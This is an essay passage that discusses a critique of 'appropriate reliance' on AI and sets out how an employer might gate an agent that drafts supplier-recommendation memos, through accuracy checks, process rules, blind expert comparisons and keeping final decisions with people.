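They acknowledge that people find it hard to judge a decision apart from its result. Few would call the hiker's choice a success, even if the reasoning behind it was sound. They also consider the suggestion that researchers just need a more exact definition of appropriate reliance, based on statistical decision theory, but respond that such definitions assume known goals and a known best choice, and so work only once the problem has been settled. They argue that the concept of trust suits some problems, but that researchers also apply it to problems it doesn't suit.

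Their argument is a good reason not to give an agent one reliability score for all office work. Matching an invoice to an order is mostly a small-world problem, but choosing a supplier for the next five years isn't, because the company can't know which suppliers will survive or what it will need. An agent could correctly identify the cheapest supplier, and the company could still regret signing the contract.

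The argument is less convincing as a reason to give up gates. Benk and Sokol offer no experiment showing that people make better decisions when AI helps them structure a problem. An employer must still decide what the agent may do, even if nobody can score its advice. A staged rollout proceeds by small, reversible steps under uncertainty, much like one of the strategies on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's list.

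#### What a gate can still require

Suppose an agent writes memos recommending suppliers. A gate could begin by checking the parts that have right answers, such as prices, delivery dates and quotations from contracts. These need high accuracy because a memo contains many of them. If a memo has 40 figures and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

The gate could also set rules for how people reach the decision. A manager might have to write down the company's goals and at least two options before reading the memo. The agent might have to list the assumptions behind its recommendation and the suppliers it rejected. An auditor can check whether this happened, though people may learn to fill in the forms without thinking.

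Experienced buyers could compare memos written with and without the agent, without knowing which are which. The employer should first find out how often the buyers agree with one another. If two buyers often disagree about which of two memos is better, their preferences are weak evidence about the agent.

If these measures remain weak, the employer can instead limit the consequences of a bad recommendation. The agent can keep drafting memos, but a person should make the decision, and might start with a one-year contract rather than a five-year one. Staff should also know how little the tests cover. A manager could tell them, "We have checked that the agent quotes prices correctly, but we don't know whether its recommendations are good."
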